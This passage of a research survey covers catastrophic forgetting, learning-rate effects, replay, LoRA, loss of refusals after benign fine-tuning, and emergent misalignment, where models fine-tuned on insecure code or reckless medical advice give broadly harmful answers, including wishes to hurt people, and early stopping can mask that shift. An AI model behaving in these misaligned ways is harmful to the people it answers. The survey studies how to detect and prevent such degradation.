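
To study the cause, they pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss on ordinary text more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Longer pretraining improves the model but also makes each change to its weights more harmful. Gentle fine-tuning changes the weights less, which delays the point at which additional pretraining does more harm than good.

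*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes this fragility to the decline of the learning rate during pretraining. In the quadratic model, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If λ is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more at every step, so training at a high rate cannot settle where the curvature is high. Lowering the rate raises this limit and lets the model move into regions of higher curvature, where a weight change of a given size raises the loss more.

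The researchers estimated steepness in two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, whose pretraining held the learning rate constant before lowering it. They added noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Steepness stayed about the same while the rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The number of tokens alone does not easily explain this, though the researchers note that they have shown a correlation and not a cause.

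The final learning rate can't explain why some of the small models that Springer and colleagues trained were more fragile than others, because all of them finished pretraining at a rate of zero. The models trained on more tokens were more fragile. Longer schedules include more steps at low rates, so steepness may have more time to build up.

### When a model runs out of room

*Forgetting in Language Models* offers another reason long pretraining can make fine-tuning harder. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with six million weights would hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. A model that is already full has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

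The researchers pretrained two models of this size on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty on changes to their English predictions. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 epochs. With a weak penalty, they reached it but forgot a lot of English.

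No stopping rule can remove this lower bound on forgetting, because no setting of the model's weights does well at both tasks. Most models in these experiments had at most 46 million weights, and the researchers inferred how much of each model's capacity was in use from its size and pretraining loss. Some released models train on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so the problem may not be limited to small models. Larger models forgot less when the researchers compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning and the same target loss on the new data. This supports Kalajdzievski's suggestion that comparisons at unequal levels of learning had made large models seem to forget more than they do.

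### Replaying older data

Even when a model has spare capacity, the fine-tuning loss usually gives it no incentive to preserve existing knowledge. Replay adds that incentive by including older text, real or generated by the model, in training. *Forgetting in Language Models* adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the pretrained model's predictions and the current model's predictions on that text.

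They tested this on a 205-million-weight model they had pretrained on general web text. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics at a low learning rate and stopped when the held-out loss began to rise. Ordinary fine-tuning learned mathematics well but still forgot the older text, despite the low learning rate and early stopping. The model forgot the least with the KL penalty, and generated text worked about as well as real pretraining text.

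How replay text is used can matter more than where it comes from. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They did not have Llama's pretraining data, so they substituted text from another model's training data. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either this text or text that Llama had generated. Training Llama directly on the substitute text caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn another unfamiliar dataset.

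With replay, the model has forgotten less by the time it reaches the same performance. Early stopping cannot achieve this because it only selects a point along a run, and earlier points have less forgetting but also less learning. Replay also allows a high learning rate without the usual damage. In the experiments with small models, this saved enough steps to reach the target loss sooner, even though part of each batch was older text.

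### Low-rank updates

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each pretrained weight matrix. At rank 8, it trains only 65,536 new weights for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million. This limits the kinds of changes fine-tuning can make, but not their size.

The evidence that LoRA improves the tradeoff between learning and forgetting is mixed. In the experiments by Prashant and colleagues, it forgot 2.2 to 3.7 points less than ordinary SFT and learned slightly less. In the mathematics experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, it learned less and forgot more. Kalajdzievski found that LoRA with nearly as many trainable weights as the full model behaved much like full fine-tuning, and that smaller versions forgot less mainly because they fitted the new data less well. LoRA may still be worth using to save memory, but training few weights does not guarantee that the model keeps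 its older abilities.

### Showing the data earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ask how to protect an ability from later fine-tuning. In one experiment, they pretrained models on web text, trained them on texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry to see how much of their knowledge of music remained. For some of the models, they had also mixed part of the music data into the web text used for pretraining.

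After the music stage, which lasted until the held-out loss stopped improving, models with and without this early exposure were about equally good at music. After the chemistry stage, the exposed models had forgotten less. Feng and colleagues also varied the learning rate in the final stage and found that the exposed models forgot less at the same chemistry loss. They saw the benefit in models with 135 million and one billion weights, and also when the ability being protected was instruction following.

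The exposed models had seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another comparison in which every model saw each text exactly once. Saving all the music data for the dedicated stage gave the best results immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry stage.

They explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network. In this model, a feature that is entirely absent after pretraining cannot develop later. Without early exposure, the network can learn about music only by changing features that it also uses for other things, and fine-tuning on chemistry changes them again. With early exposure, it develops some features used only for music. The chemistry data do not activate these features, so their gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged, however long it lasts. Real networks are unlikely to separate their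 features so cleanly.

In the smaller models, mixing 1% of general text into the music stage (replay) and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, each improved the tradeoff further. In the billion-weight models, replay did less to preserve performance on music but still helped preserve general abilities.

Only developers who control pretraining can use early exposure, and they have to do so before they know how others will fine-tune the model. The usual stopping rule would not show them whether it had worked, because the held-out loss on music was nearly the same with and without early exposure until the chemistry training began.

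## Loss of safety behavior in ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a chat model that has already been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. The starting weights w0 are then the safety-trained weights, and refusing is one of the abilities that fine-tuning can damage.

### Refusals after training on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses with the worst rating before and after one epoch of fine-tuning.

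| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. With a fixed number of epochs, both also lengthen the stopping time. Together, the higher rate and the smallest batches that Qi and colleagues tried make it 20 times as long as under the recommended settings. Longer training may not fully explain the damage, however, because more epochs did not necessarily make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitted models also become worse at answering harmful requests.

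Studies disagree about how the number of epochs affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that Qi and colleagues saw a small improvement between one and five epochs, while Lyu and colleagues reported a general worsening in 2024. It adds that researchers usually run such experiments only once, and that two judging models can rate the same response differently.

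Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, describe some loss of safety as inevitable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue instead that poor training settings cause much of it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and counted a response to a harmful request as unsafe if it contained no standard refusal phrase. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, they cut the unsafe share from 16.0% to 4.6%. Averaging gradients over several batches before each step also helped.

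The effect of further training depended on the learning rate. At 0.00005, the share of unsafe responses rose early and stayed high. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% as training continued, so stopping early would have left the model less safe. In that run, the model remained about as useful.

The choice of data mattered even more. After training on 50,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, the model gave unsafe responses to only 0.2% of the requests, although Orca's training set was more than three times the size of Dolly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also reports that lower learning rates weakened refusals less, in this case when Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 13.9% of responses were unsafe even after training on the riskiest of five subsets of the data.

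### What protects refusals, and at what cost

Kim and colleagues also compared tuned settings with several explicit restraints. Usefulness in the table is a score out of 10 on an instruction-following test.

| Method | Dolly: unsafe | Dolly: usefulness | Alpaca: unsafe | Alpaca: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
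| L2 penalty on weight changes | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |
| Moving average of weights | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Kim and colleagues found that the L2 penalty on distance made the model less useful and hardly any safer. Yet across their runs, models whose weights had moved further tended to give more unsafe responses. Greater distance can therefore accompany a loss of refusals even if penalizing distance is not a good way to preserve them. However, the paper reports only one result per dataset for the penalty, and a different strength might have worked better.

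A-GEM corrects any step that would raise the loss on a set of safety examples. It preserved refusals best on this test but clearly reduced the model's usefulness. Tuning the settings takes many trial runs, and the tuned Llama model's score on harmless prompts from another test fell from 80.5 to 74.8.

The moving average is harder to interpret. At each step, the method updates

average(t) = η · average(t−1) + (1 − η) · w(t)

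Kim and colleagues attribute the success of weight averaging to the original weights that remain in the average. At their best setting, η = 0.25, the original weights make up 0.25^10 of the average after ten steps, or about one in a million. If each training step instead starts from the average, the formula only lowers the learning rate by a quarter. Neither reading explains such a large improvement.

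Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data gave only partial protection. Adding 500 to Alpaca reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses rated most harmful from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better. *AsFT* (2025) reports that methods of this kind work only within a narrow range of learning rates. Its own method, which penalizes weight changes that depart from a direction associated with safety training, worked over a wider range. Restricting movement in a comparison direction left harmfulness high at every penalty strength, so the direction of the restraint mattered as well as its strength.

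*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that developers should limit the share of safety prompts on which the model gets worse, rather than the average loss over all of them. If the loss falls by 0.2 on 90 prompts and rises by 1 on the other 10, the average loss still falls, but the model may now answer some requests that it used to refuse.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can cause bad behavior far outside that set, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to hurt people.

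If the model learns the narrow task before the broad change appears, stopping training between the two could keep the narrow behavior without the broad change. This would help someone who wants only the narrow behavior, such as a teacher who needs realistic bad medical advice for students to correct.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such a point in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on about 5,400 examples of insecure code and trained a control model on secure code. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than its control, because any fine-tuning can lower the score somewhat.

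Two models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three in only one. Each affected run lasted about 40 steps. For each of these runs, the table gives the last checkpoint before significant misalignment and how much of the final coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step | Narrow task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 100% |
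| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

The models had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. This is the best evidence that early stopping can separate a narrow skill from a broad change in behavior. But the right step to stop at varied widely, even between two runs of the same model, so stopping every run at the same step would not have worked, and a developer would have to test for misalignment during training.

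The definition of a safe checkpoint is also lenient. A small but real difference from the control can fail to reach statistical significance, and Schreiber and Goldstein picked each checkpoint using the same scores they used to judge it safe.

Early-stopped models were also tested with instructions designed to draw out bad behavior. When instructed to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). Under several such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. In Qwen3-235B, early stopping seems to have hidden much of the change rather than prevented it.

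GPT-4o's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the narrow task, and the gap in alignment between it and the control shrank by 76.5%. A lower learning rate also shortens the stopping time, so this result does not show whether the benefit came from smaller steps or from less training overall.

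### When the narrow and broad changes come together

Early stopping worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after learning 90% of the task. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss. This figure is not directly comparable with the 93% for code, which was measured by testing coding skill rather than by training loss. The misalignment test also includes questions about human safety, which are closer to medical advice than to code, so some of the measured misalignment may only be the models giving the kind of bad advice they were trained to give.

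In the code experiments, 13 runs lowered truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA. Stopping early avoided this in 11 of them, and the model still learned an average of 99% of the narrow task. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned 6% of the task. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both, so a developer who monitors only one could miss the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less reason to expect a good stopping point. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment rose steadily as the training loss on the narrow task fell. They tried to reduce misalignment without raising the training loss by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced a model with clearly better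 alignment at the same or a lower training loss. Apparent advantages shrank when they tested the models on more questions, which suggests the advantages were mostly noise.

These results can be compatible with those of Schreiber and Goldstein. A model may master a skill such as writing insecure code while its training loss is still falling, because it keeps growing more confident in the exact wording of the examples. If misalignment keeps rising as the loss falls, stopping once the skill levels off avoids some misalignment with little reduction in skill. A significance test also makes a gradual increase seem to begin at a particular step. But in at least one DeepSeek run the alignment score fell sharply after step 8, so the change is not always gradual.

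### Constraints during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several constraints under the same conditions, but did not include early stopping. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on bad examples from four fields (code, law, medicine and security). They then counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions and to questions from the same field as the training examples. Misaligned answers in the same field meant that the model had learned the narrow task.

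They also trained the model on two harmless tasks that require large changes: arithmetic with the meanings of +, −, × and ÷ swapped, and answering questions in Faroese. The first two columns below are averages over the four fields, calculated from their results, and the last two give the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, same field | Exchanged symbols | Faroese |
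|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| 5% random safe data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also halved learning of the narrow task and prevented the model from learning the exchanged symbols. Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty discouraged the changes those examples were meant to produce. It did not hurt performance in Faroese, so how much it interferes with learning depends on the task. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a KL penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%, but a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 61.3%, below the model's accuracy before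 training.

The feature-distance penalty, which measures changes in activations, had almost no effect on either kind of misalignment. Results were similar at every strength from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty was probably too weak throughout that range. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a stronger one would help.

Mixing in safe data, a form of replay, worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues improved on random selection by choosing harmless examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals because including them had made answers to ordinary questions less coherent. A larger model needed more of this data. After fine-tuning on medical advice, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 35.4% of the time without a constraint, 7.9% with 5% selected safe data and 0.4% with 50%. These figures come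 from single runs.

The fields differed in how easily the KL penalty could separate the narrow task from the broad change:

| KL penalty strength | Code: unrelated | Code: same field | Medicine: unrelated | Medicine: same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
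| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

For code, a strength of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and preserved 97% of the narrow behavior. For medicine, it removed only about half of the misalignment, and removing most of it meant losing much of the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same contrast with early stopping. When the narrow examples closely resemble the behavior to be avoided, neither method separates the narrow behavior from the broad misalignment well, but safe data separated them in both fields.

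Limiting only parameter distance might even favor broad misalignment over misalignment in one field. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could prevent broad misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a little further training without the penalty.

The length of training can matter even while a constraint is applied. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. The penalty leaves other features free to change, so longer training can produce the same behavior through them.

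## Training length on small instruction datasets

Developers often have only a few thousand examples of the answers they want a model to give. The usual stopping rule ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling, which would happen after one or two epochs on a dataset this small. In many experiments, the model's answers kept improving long after that point.

### Why the loss can rise while answers improve

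The held-out loss depends on the probability that the model gives to each token of an answer someone else wrote. A reader judges the whole answer that the model writes. Suppose that two words would do equally well at every point in a 20-word answer, and that the held-out answers use each of them half the time. Two models might then compare as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one good word | 45% | 98% |
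| Probability of the other good word | 45% | 1% |
| Probability of an unsuitable word | 10% | 1% |
| Held-out loss per word | 0.80 | 2.31 |
| Chance of 20 words with no unsuitable one | 12% | 82% |

Model B has nearly three times the loss because it gave half of the held-out words a probability of only 1%, and each of those adds 4.6 nats. Yet it writes a clean answer far more often, though the answer is nearly the same every time. Long training on a few examples pushes a model from A toward B, since the training loss is lowest when every token in the examples has a probability of 1.

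The loss also averages over all parts of an answer, and some parts can improve while others get worse. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes this in a card-arithmetic task where the models had to read J, Q and K as 11, 12 and 13, a different rule from the one in training. During part of the fine-tuning, the models got worse at reading the cards, which raised the loss, but better at the arithmetic that followed a correct reading. Accuracy under the new rule rose along with the loss.

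### From BERT to LIMA

Researchers debated training length on small datasets when fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify text. Runs that differed only in their random seeds could end with quite different accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports 2,100 such runs on four datasets. For a given computing budget, stopping poor runs early improved the expected result. This kind of early stopping helps choose between runs but doesn't help decide how long a good run should last.

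BERT was customarily fine-tuned for three epochs, but *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) found that longer training usually improved both accuracy and stability. On some datasets, replacing part of the pretrained network with random weights before fine-tuning still helped, so keeping all of w0 was not always best. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traced failed runs to vanishing gradients early in training, a problem that stopping sooner can't fix. It concluded that neither forgetting nor small datasets sufficiently explained the failures. All these models output a single label, so the studies could not show a gap between held-out loss and the quality of written answers.

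That gap appeared in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the model overfitted by held-out loss after one epoch, but more epochs improved people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI chose the final checkpoint by its score from a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. The paper gives no measurements of how the abilities GPT-3 already had changed over the 16 epochs.

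In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Held-out loss rose as the answers improved, so they read the model's answers to 50 other prompts and picked a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs. This is still early stopping, but based on answer quality instead of held-out loss. In a comparison on 300 prompts, people rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues judged written answers and did not report whether the model lost knowledge or skills during fine-tuning.

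Ten epochs on LIMA's 1,000 examples, in batches of 32, take only about 310 steps. One epoch on Alpaca's 52,000 examples would take 1,625 at the same batch size. LIMA's learning rate started at 0.00001 and declined, and its sum over the first ten epochs gives a stopping time of about 0.002. Under Adam, each weight can therefore have moved by only about 0.002, so a model can still be close to its pretrained weights after seeing every example ten times.

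### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated their data many more times, training models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction until the training loss was almost zero. The learning rate was only 0.000001, so the 5,000 steps gave a stopping time of at most 0.005. The models then continued 300 texts from fiction, news and Wikipedia, and people compared each continuation with the original one.

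The table gives the share of continuations that people rated at least as good as the original. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, here measured on the opening words of the same texts. The models generated the most probable token at each step, except in the random-sampling column.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rating before | Rating before, with sampling | Rating after |
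|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% |

The original models were a weak baseline because they tend to get stuck repeating themselves when they always choose the most probable token. Sampling largely avoids this. Compared with sampling from the original models, the 8-billion-weight Llama gained only about 4 points, while TinyLlama still gained 13.

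Training must have changed which tokens the model ranks first, because sharper predictions alone cannot explain the improvement. A model that always picks the most probable token writes the same text whether that token has a probability of 40% or 90%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that reaching a very low training loss teaches a model to rank suitable words at the top, even when its probabilities are poor, but they have not tested this directly. Their main experiments also measure the quality of continuations, so they provide little evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

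### Repeating long reasoning examples

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and good examples of such reasoning are expensive to produce. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training once on many examples with training repeatedly on a few. They fine-tuned three pretrained models with one example per step, and every run in the table took 51,200 steps. The accuracies are averages over two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

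| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For each model, all the runs used the same learning rate and schedule, so they had the same stopping time. The differences in their results come entirely from which examples they used at each step. Kopiczko and colleagues had also chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, which if anything favored the runs without repetition.

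Longer training on a fixed dataset also helped: Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose from 22.1% after 4 epochs on 1,600 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B to 35.5% after 16. The loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose throughout as accuracy improved, so the usual rule of stopping when held-out loss rises would have ended training far too early.

Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model's most probable token matches nearly every token in its training examples. Olmo3-7B matched 98% of tokens after 16 epochs, about when its accuracy leveled off. The signal came slightly late for Qwen3-4B, which was most accurate after 8 epochs, when it matched 96%, and had become less accurate by the time it matched 99.9%.

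Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the length limit gives no answer. On the science questions, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its attempts after one epoch and 99% after 16. Of the finished attempts, 43% were correct after one epoch and 41% after 16. The questions the model could finish after one epoch may have been the easier ones, so these figures could hide some improvement in reasoning, but they don't suggest a large one. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) treats a high share of cut-off answers as a sign that supervised training has not gone on long enough.

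If repetition mainly teaches a model how to present reasoning it can already do, the correctness of the examples should matter little. Consistent with this, Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on one set of competition problems after 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 37.3% after training on correct solutions. They suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more instructive.

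A short run can still work best on a very small dataset. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 50 reasoning examples. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 19.3% after 50 steps, 18.6% after 100 and 15.1% after 200. Stopping early helped here, but changing the weights too little also hurt accuracy, as 50 steps at a tenth of the learning rate gave only 8.5%.

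### Memorization, diversity and confidence

A model can memorize its training examples and still rarely copy them. Fewer than 2% of the hyperfitted models' texts shared a passage of more than 10 tokens with the training data, though the longest shared passage had 40. When Carlsson and colleagues prevented the models from copying longer passages, ratings fell only slightly, from 42.9% to 41.2% for the 8-billion-weight Llama. When they trained that model on the same passages in a different order, the most probable next token differed about 30% of the time, so the model's predictions did not depend only on the passages it had memorized.

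Diversity is more likely to suffer. Researchers often measure it with pass@k, the number of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that pass@1 rises during supervised fine-tuning while pass@k quickly falls for larger k. Moving the model partway back, by averaging its latest weights with those of an early checkpoint, almost completely restored pass@k and also improved pass@1. Stopping at either checkpoint would not have achieved both.

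The data repetition experiments show a similar loss of diversity, but only in some models and after much more training. Going from 16 epochs to 32 barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 70.9% to 61.6%. For Olmo3-7B, that share rose from 68.5% to 73.7%. Early in training, more repetition raised this share in all three models, probably because more of their attempts reached an answer.

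Long training also makes a model overconfident. In the hyperfitting study, the average probability of Llama's most likely next token rose from 48% to 74%, while its perplexity on the same texts rose from 13 to 103. A program that uses these probabilities to decide when to trust the model would do badly, even if the model wrote well. Held-out loss is a suitable measure for this purpose because it penalizes misplaced confidence.

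### Abilities outside the trained task

Kopiczko and colleagues tested for forgetting with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Olmo3-7B lost less accuracy after many epochs on 200 examples than after the same number of steps on new examples. This is reassuring about stored knowledge, but the test only compares the probabilities of given answer options. Joshi and colleagues found much less forgetting with that format than with written responses.

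In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on written responses for four business tasks, with 5,000 examples per task, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But an automated judge's scores on the trained task stayed level or improved through eight epochs. The judge was not independent, because the training examples had been revised until they passed the same evaluation.

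In about half the cases, however, the models got worse at IFEval, a test of following precise general instructions. The 8-billion-weight base models scored 0.78 on it before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a support task, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have avoided most of the damage on that task, but only by coincidence, since the held-out examples did not test general instruction following. Across all the tasks, though, most of the damage had happened by two epochs, and further epochs added to it.

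Both the learning rate and the number of epochs mattered. In one pair of eight-epoch runs on the support task, the IFEval score was 0.39 with a declining rate and 0.15 with a constant one, though the held-out losses were almost equal. A constant rate also gives a longer stopping time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the final small steps.

O'Neill and colleagues found held-out loss useful for choosing a learning rate and batch size, because among one-epoch runs of the same model on the same task, those with a lower loss generally scored higher with the judge. They also found that training on 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than the same amount of training repeated on 5,000, in all 12 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for repetition, because Kopiczko and colleagues measured accuracy, which in their experiments improved as the loss got worse.

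### When more training follows

The model that scores best after supervised fine-tuning may be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical reasoning and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Eight epochs of supervised fine-tuning gave better scores than two before reinforcement learning, but worse scores afterward. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the scores before reinforcement learning rose through four epochs, while the final scores stopped improving after two.

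Held-out loss was useful here. Kang and colleagues ranked supervised models by several measures and compared each ranking with the final results, where a rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

| Measure before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Their form of reinforcement learning makes progress on a problem only if the model sometimes solves it, so a model whose answers have become less diverse has less to learn from. A rising held-out loss can be a sign of this before accuracy falls. Still, in most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. They tested only mathematics, so the results do not show what happened to other abilities.

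In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) looked for a different hidden drawback. Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with LoRA on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, each with the same learning rate and for 140 steps, then trained the copies further on everyday instructions. The table gives their accuracy on other mathematics problems.

| First stage | After first stage | After 267 more steps | After 20 more steps at triple the rate |
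|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 579 problems, a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Repeating the texts caused the weakness, since the model that saw the same few problems with new solutions was unharmed. Training for 20 steps at triple the original learning rate did much more damage than 267 steps at the original rate, though its stopping time was less than a quarter as long. Sheikh also tried 60 steps at the original rate, which gives the same stopping time as the 20 faster steps. After those 60 steps, the model trained on repeated texts had lost 13 points more than the model that saw each text once. At triple the rate, the difference was 36 points.

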